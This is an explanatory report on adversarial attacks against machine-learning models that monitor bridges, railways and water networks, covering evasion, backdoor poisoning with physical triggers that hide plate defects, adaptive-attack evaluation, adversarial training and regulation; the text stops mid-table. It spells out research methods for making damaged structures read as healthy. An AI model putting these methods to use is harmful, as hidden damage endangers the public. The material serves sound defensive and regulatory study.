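# Adversarial robustness of AI in infrastructure asset management: defences, law and enforceable standards

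## Asset-management AI, adversarial attacks and what makes a standard enforceable

Infrastructure asset management means deciding when to inspect, maintain, restrict the use of or replace assets such as bridges, railways, water mains and power lines over their lifetimes. Owners have many ageing assets and too little money for all of them. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) reports that the 2025 federal inventory rated 43.7% of US bridges as good, 49.6% as fair and 6.7% as poor, and it projects a bridge funding gap of $373 billion between 2024 and 2033. Owners have therefore turned to machine learning models, which derive their rules from example data, to help estimate the condition of assets and choose which need attention first.

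Asset-management models depend on sensor readings, images and records that someone could alter. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs when someone alters its data to make it fail. If a model that classifies bridges as sound or damaged is not robust, an attacker could make it classify a damaged bridge as sound, and the bridge may stay open.

### What the models do, and how widely owners use them

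Structural health monitoring (SHM) infers damage in a structure from sensors fixed to it or passing over it. Bridge sensors are often accelerometers, which record how the deck shakes under traffic. In the simplest model, a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the natural frequency is f = (1/2π)√(k/m), so a 10% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by about 5%. Real bridges have many such frequencies, and temperature shifts them too. Engineers therefore train models on long recordings to separate the pattern of damage from ordinary variation.

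Vibration monitoring of this kind is still largely at the trial stage. In *Roadmap*, their survey of AI in structural health monitoring (SHM), Laflamme, Blasch and colleagues (2026) found that engineers have deployed very few AI methods in the field and that civil uses remain mostly in research. They point to scarce labelled data from damaged structures, differences between structures, and the difficulty of certifying AI for safety-critical work. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) describes one pilot, BRACE2, a platform for assessing bridges after earthquakes and accidents, which its developers tried on five bridges in California and later extended to 22. After a first stage of monitoring, the West Virginia highway agency (WVDOH) plans to install sensors on six more bridges over the Ohio River.

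Railway inspection is further along. On the East Coast Main Line in Britain, the train operator LNER and the track owner Network Rail have fitted monitoring equipment to passenger trains. Cameras under two of these trains have scanned the track since January 2026 and now cover most of a network of nearly 1,000 miles each week, according to RailAdvent's *Use of damage assessment technology to be expanded across the East Coast* (2026). A second system, PANDAS, has sensors in the pantograph, the arm on the roof that collects current from the overhead wire. According to Rail Technology Magazine, machine learning analyses the contact between arm and wire, and the results go to Network Rail's engineers. Global Railway Review dates the wider rollout of PANDAS to 2025. RailAdvent reports that over twelve months it identified 19 defects in the overhead line that could have led to at least four major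 incidents, though that estimate is presumably the operators' own. These systems are in routine use, but engineers still decide on the repair.

In a water network, sensors along the pipes record pressure, which varies with demand over the day. A burst or leak lowers the pressure at nearby sensors more than demand would explain. A model trained on data from normal days can flag the discrepancy and indicate where to dig. It is unclear how many utilities use such models routinely and how many are still testing them.

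Other uses are between trial and routine use. Colorado's transport department paired drones with computer vision and cut the time on site from two weeks to two hours for some bridges, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Intelligent Transportation Systems for Asset Management*. At the engineering firm HDR, Maryam Bostani trained models on the public bridge inventory to forecast bridge condition and compare repair strategies, then tested them on five to ten years of records withheld from training. ASCE reports that engineers at HDR decide what to do with the forecasts. The National Academies' *Implementing and Leveraging Machine Learning at State Departments of Transportation* (2024) describes a 2022 survey that asked American state agencies about their most widely adopted machine-learning application. Five respondents said it was in production and ten said it was still in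 research and development.

### How an attacker alters the data

An adversarial example is an input slightly changed on purpose to make a model give a wrong output. Let x be the original input (such as a series of acceleration readings or the pixels of a photograph), y its true label and f the model. The altered input x′ is an adversarial example if x′ is close to x and f(x′) ≠ y. Researchers measure closeness in several ways, most simply by the largest change to any single reading or pixel.

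The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that a test allows the attacker to make. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used a budget of 0.031 for many of their tests on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is about 8 of 256 brightness steps, too little for a person to notice. The choice is less obvious for a vibration signal, where the budget has to reflect the sensor's accuracy and what an engineer would notice on a plot. A defence that holds at one ε may fail at twice that value.

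The standard way to find such an input is projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from x and computes the gradient of the model's error, which gives the direction to change each reading to increase the error. They then move each reading a small step in that direction, cut back any change that exceeds ε, and repeat. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps.

An evasion attack targets the inputs of a model already in use, while a poisoning attack alters the data or components from which developers train the model. One form of poisoning leaves a backdoor, which makes the model give the output the attacker wants when a chosen trigger appears in the input, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The model otherwise works normally. Poisoning matters for infrastructure because owners retrain their models as conditions change. NIST (2025), the American standards institute,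 describes the problem for models that detect attacks on industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these models on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual drift in the signals. An attacker who feeds in false sensor signals during that period can teach the detector to accept them later.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the full model and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. This makes an attack harder, but NIST notes that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, find adversarial examples for it, and try them on the real target, since an input that fools one model often fools another. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, found that altered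 images still fool current commercial models whose internals the attacker cannot see.

An adversarial attack differs from noise or a broken sensor. Suppose a model adds up 1,000 readings, each multiplied by a weight of the same size but varying sign, and reports damage when the total passes a threshold. Random errors of size ε largely cancel out, shifting the total by roughly √1,000, or about 32, times the effect of one error. An attacker who knows the signs can change each reading by ε in whichever direction moves the total towards "healthy". This shifts the total by 1,000 times the effect of one error, about thirty times as much as the random errors do. A model can therefore pass a demanding noise test and still fail under attack.

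Faults and clerical errors can also mislead a model. Sensors stick or drift, and Bostani found that a bridge's identification number in the American inventory sometimes changes during the bridge's life, so she had to write programs to join its records. An attack differs from these errors because someone chooses it to move a particular bridge past a particular threshold. The two are harder to tell apart in practice, because an attacker can imitate a fault, and an engineer who sees a slow drift will probably suspect the sensor before sabotage.

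### Hidden damage and false alarms

Lan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human threats in AI-driven asset management systems*, a paper from Aalto University in Finland, state the concern for bridges directly. Someone could disturb the signals from a healthy structure so that they appear damaged, or disguise the signals from a damaged one as healthy, and they warn that the consequences could be catastrophic. Their case study concerns deep-learning models that monitor a bridge through traffic events. (The symposium's programme lists the talk, under the title *Human threats and defenses in AI-driven asset management systems*, as withdrawn after submission, whereas the university's repository lists the paper as published.)

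The railway case illustrates both harms. In January 2026, a week after a serious disruption in Cambridgeshire, PANDAS detected a developing fault near Retford, and crews repaired it overnight without affecting passengers. If an attacker suppressed an alert like that, the fault would grow until the wire came down. A fabricated alert would send a crew out at night to a sound piece of line. On a bridge, it could lead to a closure, long diversions and an expensive inspection that finds nothing.

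A false alarm tends to be corrected when somebody inspects the asset. The lasting harm is to trust, because after several wasted visits staff may start to discount alerts, including true ones. Damage hidden from the model triggers no alert, so it persists until an inspector arrives for some other reason. The danger depends largely on whether the owner has kept up inspections that take place regardless of the model's output, or has cut them back because the model seemed reliable.

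A contractor whose payment depends on the recorded condition of an asset, or an owner who would rather postpone a closure, could have a motive to remove signs of damage from the data, and both would have easier access to it than a hostile outsider would.

### Why results against fixed attacks count for little

Researchers have proposed several kinds of defence. In adversarial training, developers train the model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Input screening checks, filters or rejects inputs before anyone relies on the model's output. Physics-based redundancy compares the data, or the model's output, with the predictions of a mechanical, hydraulic or electrical model. Papers usually report a defended model's clean accuracy, which is the share of correct outputs on unaltered inputs, and its robust accuracy, which is the share on attacked inputs.

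Robust accuracy means little without a description of the attack. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. A fixed attack is one devised for other models and run unchanged, so a good result against it is little evidence that the defence would withstand an adaptive attacker.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed how much less a defence can detect when the attacker knows about it. One of the ten detection methods they studied adds an extra output class to the classifier, reserved for adversarial examples. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, it detected 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the defended model, searching for images that it would classify as the wrong digit and not as adversarial. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change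 to the image rose by only about 10%. Attacks tailored in this way evaded all ten methods. Five methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

The following year Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. Such a defence stops gradient descent from finding adversarial examples without removing them, for instance by passing the input through a filter that has no well-defined derivative. Since such a filter returns nearly the same image that it receives, the attacker can run it as usual but treat its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient. With this and two related techniques, the researchers circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Several defences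 that had claimed high robustness kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. Adversarial training did not fail in this way, and one version kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, which is an improvement but too low to justify keeping a bridge open.

By 2020, nearly all researchers proposing defences reported testing them against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented thirteen more defences. The original tests had often reused an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defence, without rethinking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new tools, but they had to work carefully through each case, and no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They added that some of the underlying techniques may yet improve robustness,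 if strong adaptive tests confirm it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern with language models. They bypassed twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

The 2017, 2018 and 2020 results come almost entirely from small images and standard benchmarks, and from attackers with full access to the model, so they may not carry over directly to bridges and pipes. Someone tampering with accelerometers may be a weaker attacker, who controls only a few of them and never sees the model. But the defences failed because their designers had tested them against attacks that were not built to beat them, not because of anything peculiar to photographs, and a designer of monitoring systems can make the same mistake. If a published robustness figure for an infrastructure model rests on a fixed attack,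 it is best read as evidence, at most, of how the model performs when the attacker has not studied the defence.

### Whether anyone has done it

None of the works named above documents a real attack on an asset-management model. The demonstrations are experiments, including one on data from a laboratory frame at Los Alamos. NIST describes evasion outside the laboratory only for face verification and phishing-page detection, and for malware detection it lists only demonstrations by researchers. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that adversarial examples had until then "mostly remained a theoretical curiosity". The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence of safety, because an owner who discovered one might not publish it, and a successful attack could be mistaken for a sensor fault or for ordinary deterioration that the model had missed.

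The real attacks that NIST reports used crude methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring instead of using gradient methods. People trying to defeat the identity checks of several American state agencies wore masks or held up pictures of somebody else. Early attacks on infrastructure models, if they come, may be just as crude (a covered lens, or a recording of last month's vibrations played back), and a test that permits only tiny, carefully optimised changes would miss them.

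### The four parts of an enforceable standard

If owners and suppliers do not voluntarily test against adaptive attackers, a regulator might require them to. A rule needs more than wording about robustness to do this. As a working definition for comparing laws, draft standards and inspection rules, an enforceable standard has four parts: a named duty-holder, a repeatable test with a pass mark, a body that checks compliance, and a sanction. No statute defines the term this way.

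A rule needs to name the duty-holder because monitoring systems involve several parties. One firm supplies the sensors, another trains the model, a third integrates the two, and the bridge owner acts on the result. If the rule requires only that "the system" be robust, each party can blame the others after a failure.

The test is the hardest part of the standard. A usable test would have to fix the perturbation budget, the attacker's access to the model, the measure of success, and the minimum clean and robust accuracy. If the standard also fixes the attack, any laboratory can repeat the test, but a supplier can pass with a defence that merely obscures the gradient. If it instead requires a skilled team to attack the system however it can, the result is better evidence of robustness, but a second team may reach a different result, and the supplier can fairly object that passing depends on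 who does the testing. The finding that nobody can automate adaptive attacks is therefore a legal problem as well as a technical one. A possible compromise is to prescribe the procedure (the testers' access, time, qualifications and independence from the supplier) and apply the pass mark to the worst result they obtain. This would be expensive, and the test would have to be repeated whenever the model was retrained.

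The body that checks compliance must have access to the model and the data, not just the supplier's own certificate. It also needs staff who can tell a serious adaptive attack from a token one, a skill that road, rail and water inspectorates have had little reason to acquire.

A sanction may be a fine, but for infrastructure other penalties could have more effect, such as taking the product off the market or forbidding an owner to rely on the model's output when deciding to postpone an inspection. The four parts can be in separate documents. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets penalties but leaves much of the technical detail to separate standards, so how well compliance with those duties can be tested depends on the standards.

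## Two attacks shown on monitored structures: altered readings and poisoned training data

Researchers have deceived structural health monitoring models in two ways. One group altered the readings given to a trained model. Another poisoned a model's training data so that an object placed on the structure would later hide a defect. A model with this backdoor could pass a test for altered readings, so a regulator would need separate requirements for each attack.

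### A laboratory frame with 17 states

Champneys, Green and colleagues (2021) knew of no earlier work that had directly examined this weakness in structural health monitoring when they wrote *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack*. They used recordings from a three-storey frame that Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had set up to test monitoring methods. A shaker pushed the base with a random force, and sensors measured that force and the acceleration at each level.

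The recordings cover 17 states of the frame. Nine count as undamaged: the normal condition, two with a 1.2 kg mass added, and six in which one or two columns have lost 87.5% of their stiffness. The eight altered states are classed as undamaged because they imitate ordinary changes in conditions that shift a structure's natural frequencies, which a useful classifier has to ignore. The other eight of the 17 states simulate damage with a bumper between the second and third storeys, and three of them also have added mass. The frame strikes the bumper when it sways far enough, much as the faces of a crack meet when it closes under load. The gap before contact ranges from 0.20 mm down to 0.05 mm, and a smaller gap represents worse damage.

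The researchers cut each of the 50 recordings for each state in half, which gave them 1,700 examples of about 13 seconds. From these they computed frequency response functions, curves that show how strongly each level of the frame responds at each frequency to a given push at the base. The peaks lie at the natural frequencies, so a trained engineer can read such a curve and would probably notice if a peak had moved. Instead of the raw vibrations, the classifier receives the curves for the base and the three storeys, joined into one list of 1,640 numbers.

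The classifier is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 16 nodes and one output for each of the 17 states. On 500 examples withheld from training, it named the right state 98.60% of the time, so an owner who looked only at clean accuracy would have little reason to reject it. It reported damage in two undamaged examples and missed no damage. In its other errors, it confused damaged states with nearly the same gap.

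### Altering every reading at once

An attacker could search for a separate alteration for each recording. Champneys and colleagues set themselves a harder task, which was to find one transformation A that turns every recording into an adversarial example. An attacker could leave such a transformation running in the data stream. They built it as a second neural network, which takes in the 1,640 numbers and puts out 1,640 altered ones, and they trained it to minimise a sum of two terms:

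J = C(f(x′), y′) + λ · D(x, x′), where x′ = A(x)

Here f is the classifier and y′ is the false label the attacker wants. C is the classification error measured against y′, so it is small when the classifier has been fooled. D is the mean squared difference between the true and altered signals, so it is small when the alteration is well disguised. The weight λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls the trade-off between the two. The false label was the state with the smallest gap for every undamaged example and the normal condition for every damaged one.

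This was a white-box attack, because the training used the classifier's gradients. On examples that the second network had not seen, the classifier labelled all but one of the damaged ones (99.58%) as undamaged and all of the undamaged ones as damaged. The researchers chose a simple method to show that an attacker would not need much skill.

It is harder to judge how well the attacks were disguised, because the researchers compared the curves by eye and did not ask independent engineers whether they looked suspicious. The altered curves followed the true signals closely. Healthy signals altered to read as damaged were almost indistinguishable from the originals, but damaged signals altered to read as healthy differed visibly in variance, so the more dangerous attack had the weaker disguise. The researchers also fixed no perturbation budget ε, so the result shows that the classifier fails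 but does not give the robust accuracy at a stated budget that a regulator would need to set a pass mark.

The attack also alters the frequency response curves after the software has computed them. Someone tampering with the accelerometers would have to find vibrations that the software would turn into the altered curves, which the researchers did not attempt. Their result therefore fits an attacker with access to the software or stored data better than one with physical access to the bridge.

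### The attack without the classifier's gradients

In the black-box version, the attacker had no access to gradients. The researchers trained a network to compress each signal into ten numbers and rebuild it from them, then searched by trial and error for a change to those numbers that would produce the false label. The attack misled the classifier in almost every case, for both damaged and undamaged examples.

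The altered signals were less convincing than before. They resembled the class the attacker wanted the classifier to report more than their original class, and Champneys and colleagues concluded that they had little chance of fooling a human observer. That seems too optimistic. The conclusion makes sense for photographs, where a person can see a cat whatever the classifier reports, but an engineer at a monitoring desk sees only the signal. If a damaged frame's signal looks like a healthy frame's, the engineer may well agree with the classifier. To notice the attack, they would need something to compare the signal with, such as an untouched copy of the data, another sensor or a visit to the structure.

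The black-box attacker in this experiment also had unusual advantages. The researchers define a black-box attack as one without access to the training data, yet they gave this attacker a set of labelled training examples. The search ran ten times, with 100 candidate transformations in each of 100 rounds, so it may have tried about 100,000 candidates, each on many signals. The researchers cite the argument that an operator can stop such attacks by limiting the number of queries.

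A variant worked better for the attacker. The researchers altered one signal at a time, put far more weight on similarity, and picked the most convincing results, in which the natural frequencies and damping looked unchanged. They acknowledge this selection but point out that an attacker could do the same. An attacker does not need a method that works every time, because a handful of missed defects is enough to make a monitoring system useless.

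### Points of entry, and the trouble with transparency

Champneys and colleagues sort the ways into a monitoring system by where the attacker gets access:

- Sensing: someone installs impostor sensors, feeds false signals to the real ones, or listens in on their data.
- Data storage: someone steals training data or model files, by break-in or over the network, and uses them to construct adversarial examples.
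- Model implementation: an insider abuses trusted access, or an outsider obtains knowledge of the model by deception or espionage.

A white-box attack mainly simulates an insider, though it also applies to any model its developers have published. The researchers consider the white-box attack the more realistic case for structural health monitoring. Insiders include contractors and owners who may have a motive to hide damage.

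The paper also raises a difficulty for certification. Public authorities will need to keep malicious or substandard monitoring systems off the market, and they could do so by requiring suppliers to make their designs transparent. But suppliers may resist for commercial reasons, and transparency makes white-box attacks easier. The conflict is less severe if suppliers disclose their models only to an examiner, in confidence, although each additional copy could also be stolen.

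An experiment from the same year on motor bearings suggests that secrecy would in any case offer limited protection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021) assumed an attacker who has similar data and knows which features the model uses, but not what kind of model it is. The features were twelve summary figures of the vibration, such as its peak and average strength. The attack uses a substitute neural network and takes a single gradient step.

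He tried this on seven kinds of model and compared their F1 scores, which are lowered by both missed faults and false reports and equal 1 for a perfect model. At a budget of 0.05 on the scaled features, the score of a quadratic discriminant model fell from 0.96 to 0.52, a random forest from 1 to 0.83 and a decision tree from 1 to 0.91. One type of support vector machine fell by only 0.01. Only the nearest-neighbours model, which labels a recording by the most similar recordings in its training data, did not fall at all, staying at 0.99. This is weak evidence that nearest neighbours is robust, because he never adapted the attack to it.

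Under attack at a budget of 0.03, the random forest reported a fault in 498 of 658 healthy samples but classified only three of 3,693 faulty samples as healthy. Its other errors mostly confused one fault with another. The attack aimed to cause errors of any kind, and it produced false alarms rather than hidden faults. Half of the Los Alamos attack aimed to hide faults, and the bearing study does not show whether an attacker with only a substitute model could do that as reliably.

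### An object on a plate that hides a defect

*SHM*, an article that the French public research institute CEA-List published in June 2026, reports an attack that starts before the model is in use. The target was a neural network that estimates the position and size of a defect in a metal plate. Piezoelectric sensors, which convert voltage into movement and back, are fixed to the plate. In a typical arrangement, like the one in *WaveGraphNet* (2026), a study of damage location on a carbon-fibre plate, one sensor sends a wave through the plate and another records it. A defect between them scatters and weakens the wave and changes its travel time. The network infers the defect from waves recorded along many such paths.

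The researchers trained the network to miss a real defect whenever a particular object, the trigger, lay on the plate. According to CEA-List, the attack succeeded in over 80% of cases with a physical object and over 90% with a digital trigger, a pattern that the researchers added to the data. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally.

As of June 2026, the team was still preparing a paper. The fullest technical account is in the slides of a September 2025 talk in Paris, *Deceiving Defect Detection*. The training data consisted of 1,810 simulated images of the plate and 272 from experiments, each labelled with the defect's position and radius. The attackers aimed to bring the estimated radius below 1 mm, a size at which the owner would not intervene. For each clean set of images, they added a poisoned set of the same size. Each poisoned image contained the trigger, and its label gave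 the correct position but a radius of zero.

The physical trigger was much harder to use than the digital one. An object on the plate disturbs the same waves as the defect, so the poisoned images confused the network about where the defect was. The team therefore changed the training objective to count only the error in the radius for poisoned images and ignore the error in position. This means the attacker in the experiment controlled the training procedure as well as half of the data. A dishonest supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's systems, could have that much control, but someone who only slips a few false records into an owner's archive could not.

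The success rates in September 2025 were also lower. The digital attack brought the estimate below 1 mm in 85.7% to 98.2% of cases, depending on the trigger. The physical attack shrank the estimate for every defect, but brought it below 1 mm in only 51.8% of cases. It also stopped working when the object and the defect hid each other from the sensors. CEA-List writes that the team has since consolidated the results, but doesn't explain how the rate rose to over 80%. In the slides, the team already claimed a high success rate for an attacker who knows where to place the object, so the newer figure may depend on favourable placement. Until the paper appears, the safest conclusion is that this kind of physical backdoor often works, at least on one plate in one laboratory.

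CEA-List describes the work as the first experimental demonstration of its kind in the world. Physical triggers themselves are older. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) showed that objects a person wears or holds can trigger a backdoor in face recognition. Huo, Schmies and colleagues (2025) used ordinary changes of lighting as the trigger for a model that detects cracks in welds, and succeeded in over 90% of cases on their test set. The French work is new in using a physical trigger on a model that analyses waves travelling through the structure.

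### Why an acceptance test does not find the backdoor

A buyer usually accepts a model after measuring its errors on a set of ordinary examples. If a backdoored model gives the same outputs as a clean one whenever the trigger is absent, the two get the same score on any test set without the trigger, however large the set is. If the trigger appears by chance in one ordinary recording in a million, a test on 10,000 recordings has about a 1% chance of including it, and the resulting error would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

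In the plate experiment of September 2025, the model poisoned with a backdoor located defects as well as the clean model, but its average error in estimating their radius was slightly larger, apparently 2.06 mm against 1.51 mm. Someone with both models could see the difference, but a buyer has only the one the supplier delivers, and an average error of 2 mm may be well within what the contract allows.

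A test of robust accuracy would probably miss the backdoor as well, because an object on the plate can change the signal by much more than the small budget ε that such a test allows. The tester could put objects on the plate, but would trigger the backdoor only with the right object in a suitable place.

Some tools search for the trigger instead. One of them, Neural Cleanse, computes the smallest pattern that would push many different inputs to the same output. An unusually small pattern is a sign of a backdoor. *Deceiving Defect Detection* adapted this method to a network that estimates sizes and found digital triggers fairly easily, though only under strong assumptions. It reports no such success with the physical trigger. The face-recognition study of 2020 found that the best defences of the time consistently failed when the triggers were physical objects. A scan of the finished model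 would therefore give a regulator little assurance, and the regulator would have to look at how the supplier made it.

### What provenance and retraining can do

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from, who labelled it and what has happened to it since. If the supplier also stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, an examiner can detect any later change. After an incident, the developers can use the record to find and remove examples from a suspect source, then retrain the model.

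Provenance records do not establish whether data was correct when it was entered. If an insider enters the wrong radius on the first day, the record will preserve that error. The same applies if an attacker feeds in false sensor signals during retraining, the weakness that NIST described. A complete record of the data would also not reveal a changed training objective, such as the one in the plate experiment, unless it included the training code and settings.

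An examiner can check a sample of the labels against the physical object. Dao, Doan and Wong observe that most backdoors with physical triggers depend on false labels, which a person may notice because the image and the label disagree. In the plate experiment, the label on every poisoned image gave a radius of zero for a defect that was present. An examiner could find these false labels by remeasuring some of the test plates and rerunning some of the simulations, although inspecting the wave images alone might not be enough. Dao and colleagues are also working on physical backdoors that keep the correct labels, which a label check would not catch.

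Independent retraining goes further because a second party trains a new model with its own code, on data it has collected or verified itself, which keeps out the supplier's backdoor. CORDIS's *Cyber-kinetic attacks using Artificial Intelligence*, a report to the European Commission on the project behind the plate experiment, gives some support for this. In a public demonstration, the poisoned model suppressed alarms when the trigger was present, and after "defensive retraining" it detected defects correctly again. The report does not specify what data the team used or whether they knew the trigger, which an owner who suspects a backdoor would not know. It is also unclear how well the retrained model would withstand an attacker who had planned for the retraining.

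If the second party trains on the supplier's poisoned data, it may reproduce the backdoor. Comparing the old and new models on ordinary examples would not reveal the backdoor, for the same reason that the acceptance test fails. The comparison becomes useful when both models run side by side in service, because their outputs would then differ when someone places the trigger. The owner would have to pay for two models and find verified examples of damage for the second, and such examples are scarce. Champneys and colleagues expected the same scarcity to limit adversarial training, which others have since tried on the Los Alamos frame.

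These measures suit a regulator better than searching for the trigger, because an inspector can check whether the records exist, remeasure a random sample and confirm that a separate party did the retraining. The draft European cybersecurity standard for AI, prEN 18282, also has clauses on poisoning. Passing all of the inspector's checks shows that a supplier's process was careful, but the model may still contain a backdoor.

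### Resistance to poisoning without resistance to evasion

A model may withstand corrupted training data and still fail when someone alters its inputs. *Evaluating the Resilience of Graph Neural Network Architectures* (Toğan, Mostofi and Tokdemir, 2026) compared four graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked records by passing information between them. It used 267,763 records of activities in large construction projects. The task was project management, so the numbers do not apply to the condition of bridges or pipes, but the contrast between the attacks is instructive.

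One of the four, a gated network, can reduce the influence of information from neighbouring records. When the researchers corrupted the training data, for instance by swapping labels, it kept an F1 score above 75% on every data set and outscored the other three. When they instead altered the inputs to the trained network, using the same one-step gradient method as in the bearing study, its average score fell from 88% to between 5% and 15%, while the other networks still scored about 55% to 57%. Toğan and colleagues attribute both results to the gating, which protects against poisoned information but also produces smooth gradients that an attacker can follow easily.

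The same group found a similar gap in other networks. In *Spatio-temporal data fusion for adversarially resilient graph neural networks*, Mostofi, Toğan and Tokdemir (2026) report that one model's performance fell from 81% to 73% when they swapped training labels and to 57% under the gradient attack. Another model's performance fell from 75% to 69% with swapped labels and to 26% under the gradient attack.

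Both studies probably understate what an adaptive attacker could do. The gradient method takes only a single step, and swapping labels is a crude form of poisoning that damages the model in general, which may show up as lower accuracy on clean data. A backdoor is designed to leave ordinary results intact, so a network that tolerates swapped labels may still be vulnerable to one. A standard that tests for only one kind of attack would therefore leave the owner exposed to the others.

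### From the laboratory to a structure in service

In both main experiments, the researchers had control that an attacker in the field would lack. At Los Alamos, a shaker applied a measured force, and a bumper with a known gap simulated damage. A road bridge moves under traffic and wind, and engineers usually do not measure those forces. The attack's success rate on such a bridge and the classifier's accuracy there before any attack are both unknown. The case study by Lan and colleagues is based on traffic, so its loading is closer to service conditions.

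Much of this research is limited by its use of artificial damage. The defect in *WaveGraphNet* is an aluminium disc taped to the plate, which scatters and delays the waves in a repeatable way but does not reproduce everything about real damage, such as the spread of corrosion or the growth of cracks. A backdoor trained on a limited set of defects may fail to hide one with a different shape, just as a model without a backdoor may fail to detect it.

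Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that backdoors in image classifiers work far less well when the trigger's appearance or location differs from that in training. An object used as a trigger on a real girder would get wet, collect dirt and perhaps shift, and a maintenance crew might remove it. To prepare the backdoor, the attacker would also need to know roughly how the object would change the waves in that particular structure.

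Field conditions would make an attack easier in other ways. Signals normally vary more in the field than in the laboratory, so an alteration that stands out in laboratory data could be mistaken for the effect of a cold night or an ageing sensor. A dishonest supplier could also rehearse the attack on the structure itself while installing the system. To find out which of these effects is stronger, an owner would have to commission an attack on a structure in service whose true condition is already known, such as a bridge awaiting demolition.

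## Adversarial training tested on a model bridge and a laboratory frame

Adversarial training held up better than the other defences that Athalye and colleagues re-examined in 2018, so it is an obvious defence to try in structural monitoring. *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested it on classifiers for a scale model of a bridge and for the Los Alamos frame used in Champneys and colleagues' attacks. Both classifiers became much harder to fool with most attacks, but under one attack the bridge classifier was still right only about a quarter of the time.

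### The min-max problem and one training step

In ordinary training, developers look for the weights θ that give the model a small total loss on the training examples. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures the error on one example and is large when the model gives the true label y a low probability. In adversarial training, developers minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over x̃ᵢ in Uᵢ of L(θ, x̃ᵢ, yᵢ) ]

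The set Uᵢ contains every version of recording i that the attacker may use, for example all those in which no reading has changed by more than ε. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the version that causes the largest loss, and in the outer minimum the developer looks for weights that keep that loss small.

At each training step, a program draws a small batch of recordings. Suppose one comes from a bridge with two cracks. The program holds the model's weights fixed and attacks the recording, for example with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, which may produce a version that the model classifies as undamaged. It keeps the label "two cracks" and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered recording. Because that alteration was computed for the old weights, the program computes new alterations at the next step, and repeats the process until the loss stops falling.

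Each training step requires one gradient computation for each of the 20 attack steps and one more to update the weights, so it takes about 21 times as much computation as an ordinary training step. An owner would need this extra computation again at every retraining.

For a neural network, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. An attack finds an alteration that is worse than its neighbours, but a much worse one may exist elsewhere in Uᵢ. The model learns to resist the alterations the training attack finds, but an attacker who searches differently may find others.

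### The model bridge and the circle loss

The bridge is a 1:20 model of a three-span concrete continuous rigid-frame bridge. Yang and colleagues pressed on the span until its floor cracked, which gave them four states: no damage, one crack, two cracks and two larger cracks. They towed a 0.3 kg car across the deck in 15 seconds while 18 accelerometers each took 8,192 readings a second, and cut the recordings into 270,000 samples. The paper gives the sample size as 320 numbers, but also as 20 values from each of 18 sensors, which would make 360. At 20 values per sensor, a sample covers about 2.4 milliseconds.

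A deep network classified 99.51% of these bridge samples correctly. Random noise of size 0.003 lowered its accuracy to 94.03%, while changes of the same size made by the basic iterative method (BIM), which is closely related to projected gradient descent, lowered it to 26.75%. For the frame, a small network with 17 hidden nodes used the same 1,640-number curves as Champneys and colleagues and reached 99.60% accuracy. With changes of size 0.1, its accuracy was 98.94% under random noise and 6.53% under BIM.

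The researchers kept the alterations to a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 to 50 decibels, meaning the signal's amplitude was roughly 18 to 316 times that of the alteration. They chose this range because ordinary sensor noise falls within it, so an engineer would have little reason to suspect tampering.

Their addition to adversarial training is a term called circle loss. Let φ(x′) be the features of an altered recording, which are the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, and let f be the classifier. The total loss is

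L = C(f(x′), y) + β · L_circle(φ(x′))

C is the usual classification error and β sets the weight of the extra term (0.01 for the bridge, 0.1 for the frame). Circle loss compares the features of pairs of recordings and is small when recordings of the same state have similar features and recordings of different states have dissimilar ones. It gives most weight to the pairs furthest from that goal. Training therefore pulls each class into a tight group and pushes the groups apart, so an attacker should need a larger alteration to move a recording from one group to another. One passage in the paper says the term increases the distance within a class, but this contradicts the formula and is evidently a slip.

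### Accuracy under four attacks

Yang and colleagues tested the classifiers with four white-box attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single gradient step, as in the bearing study, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest alteration that causes an error. It minimises the size of the alteration plus a penalty that applies until the classifier is wrong. AdvGAN uses a second neural network to generate the alterations.

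The table gives the percentage of correct classifications at ε = 0.003 for the bridge and ε = 0.1 for the frame. "PGD" is the classifier trained only on projected gradient descent attacks, and "Circle" is the one trained on a mixture of attacks with circle loss.

| Attack | Bridge, undefended | Bridge, PGD | Bridge, circle | Frame, undefended | Frame, PGD | Frame, circle |
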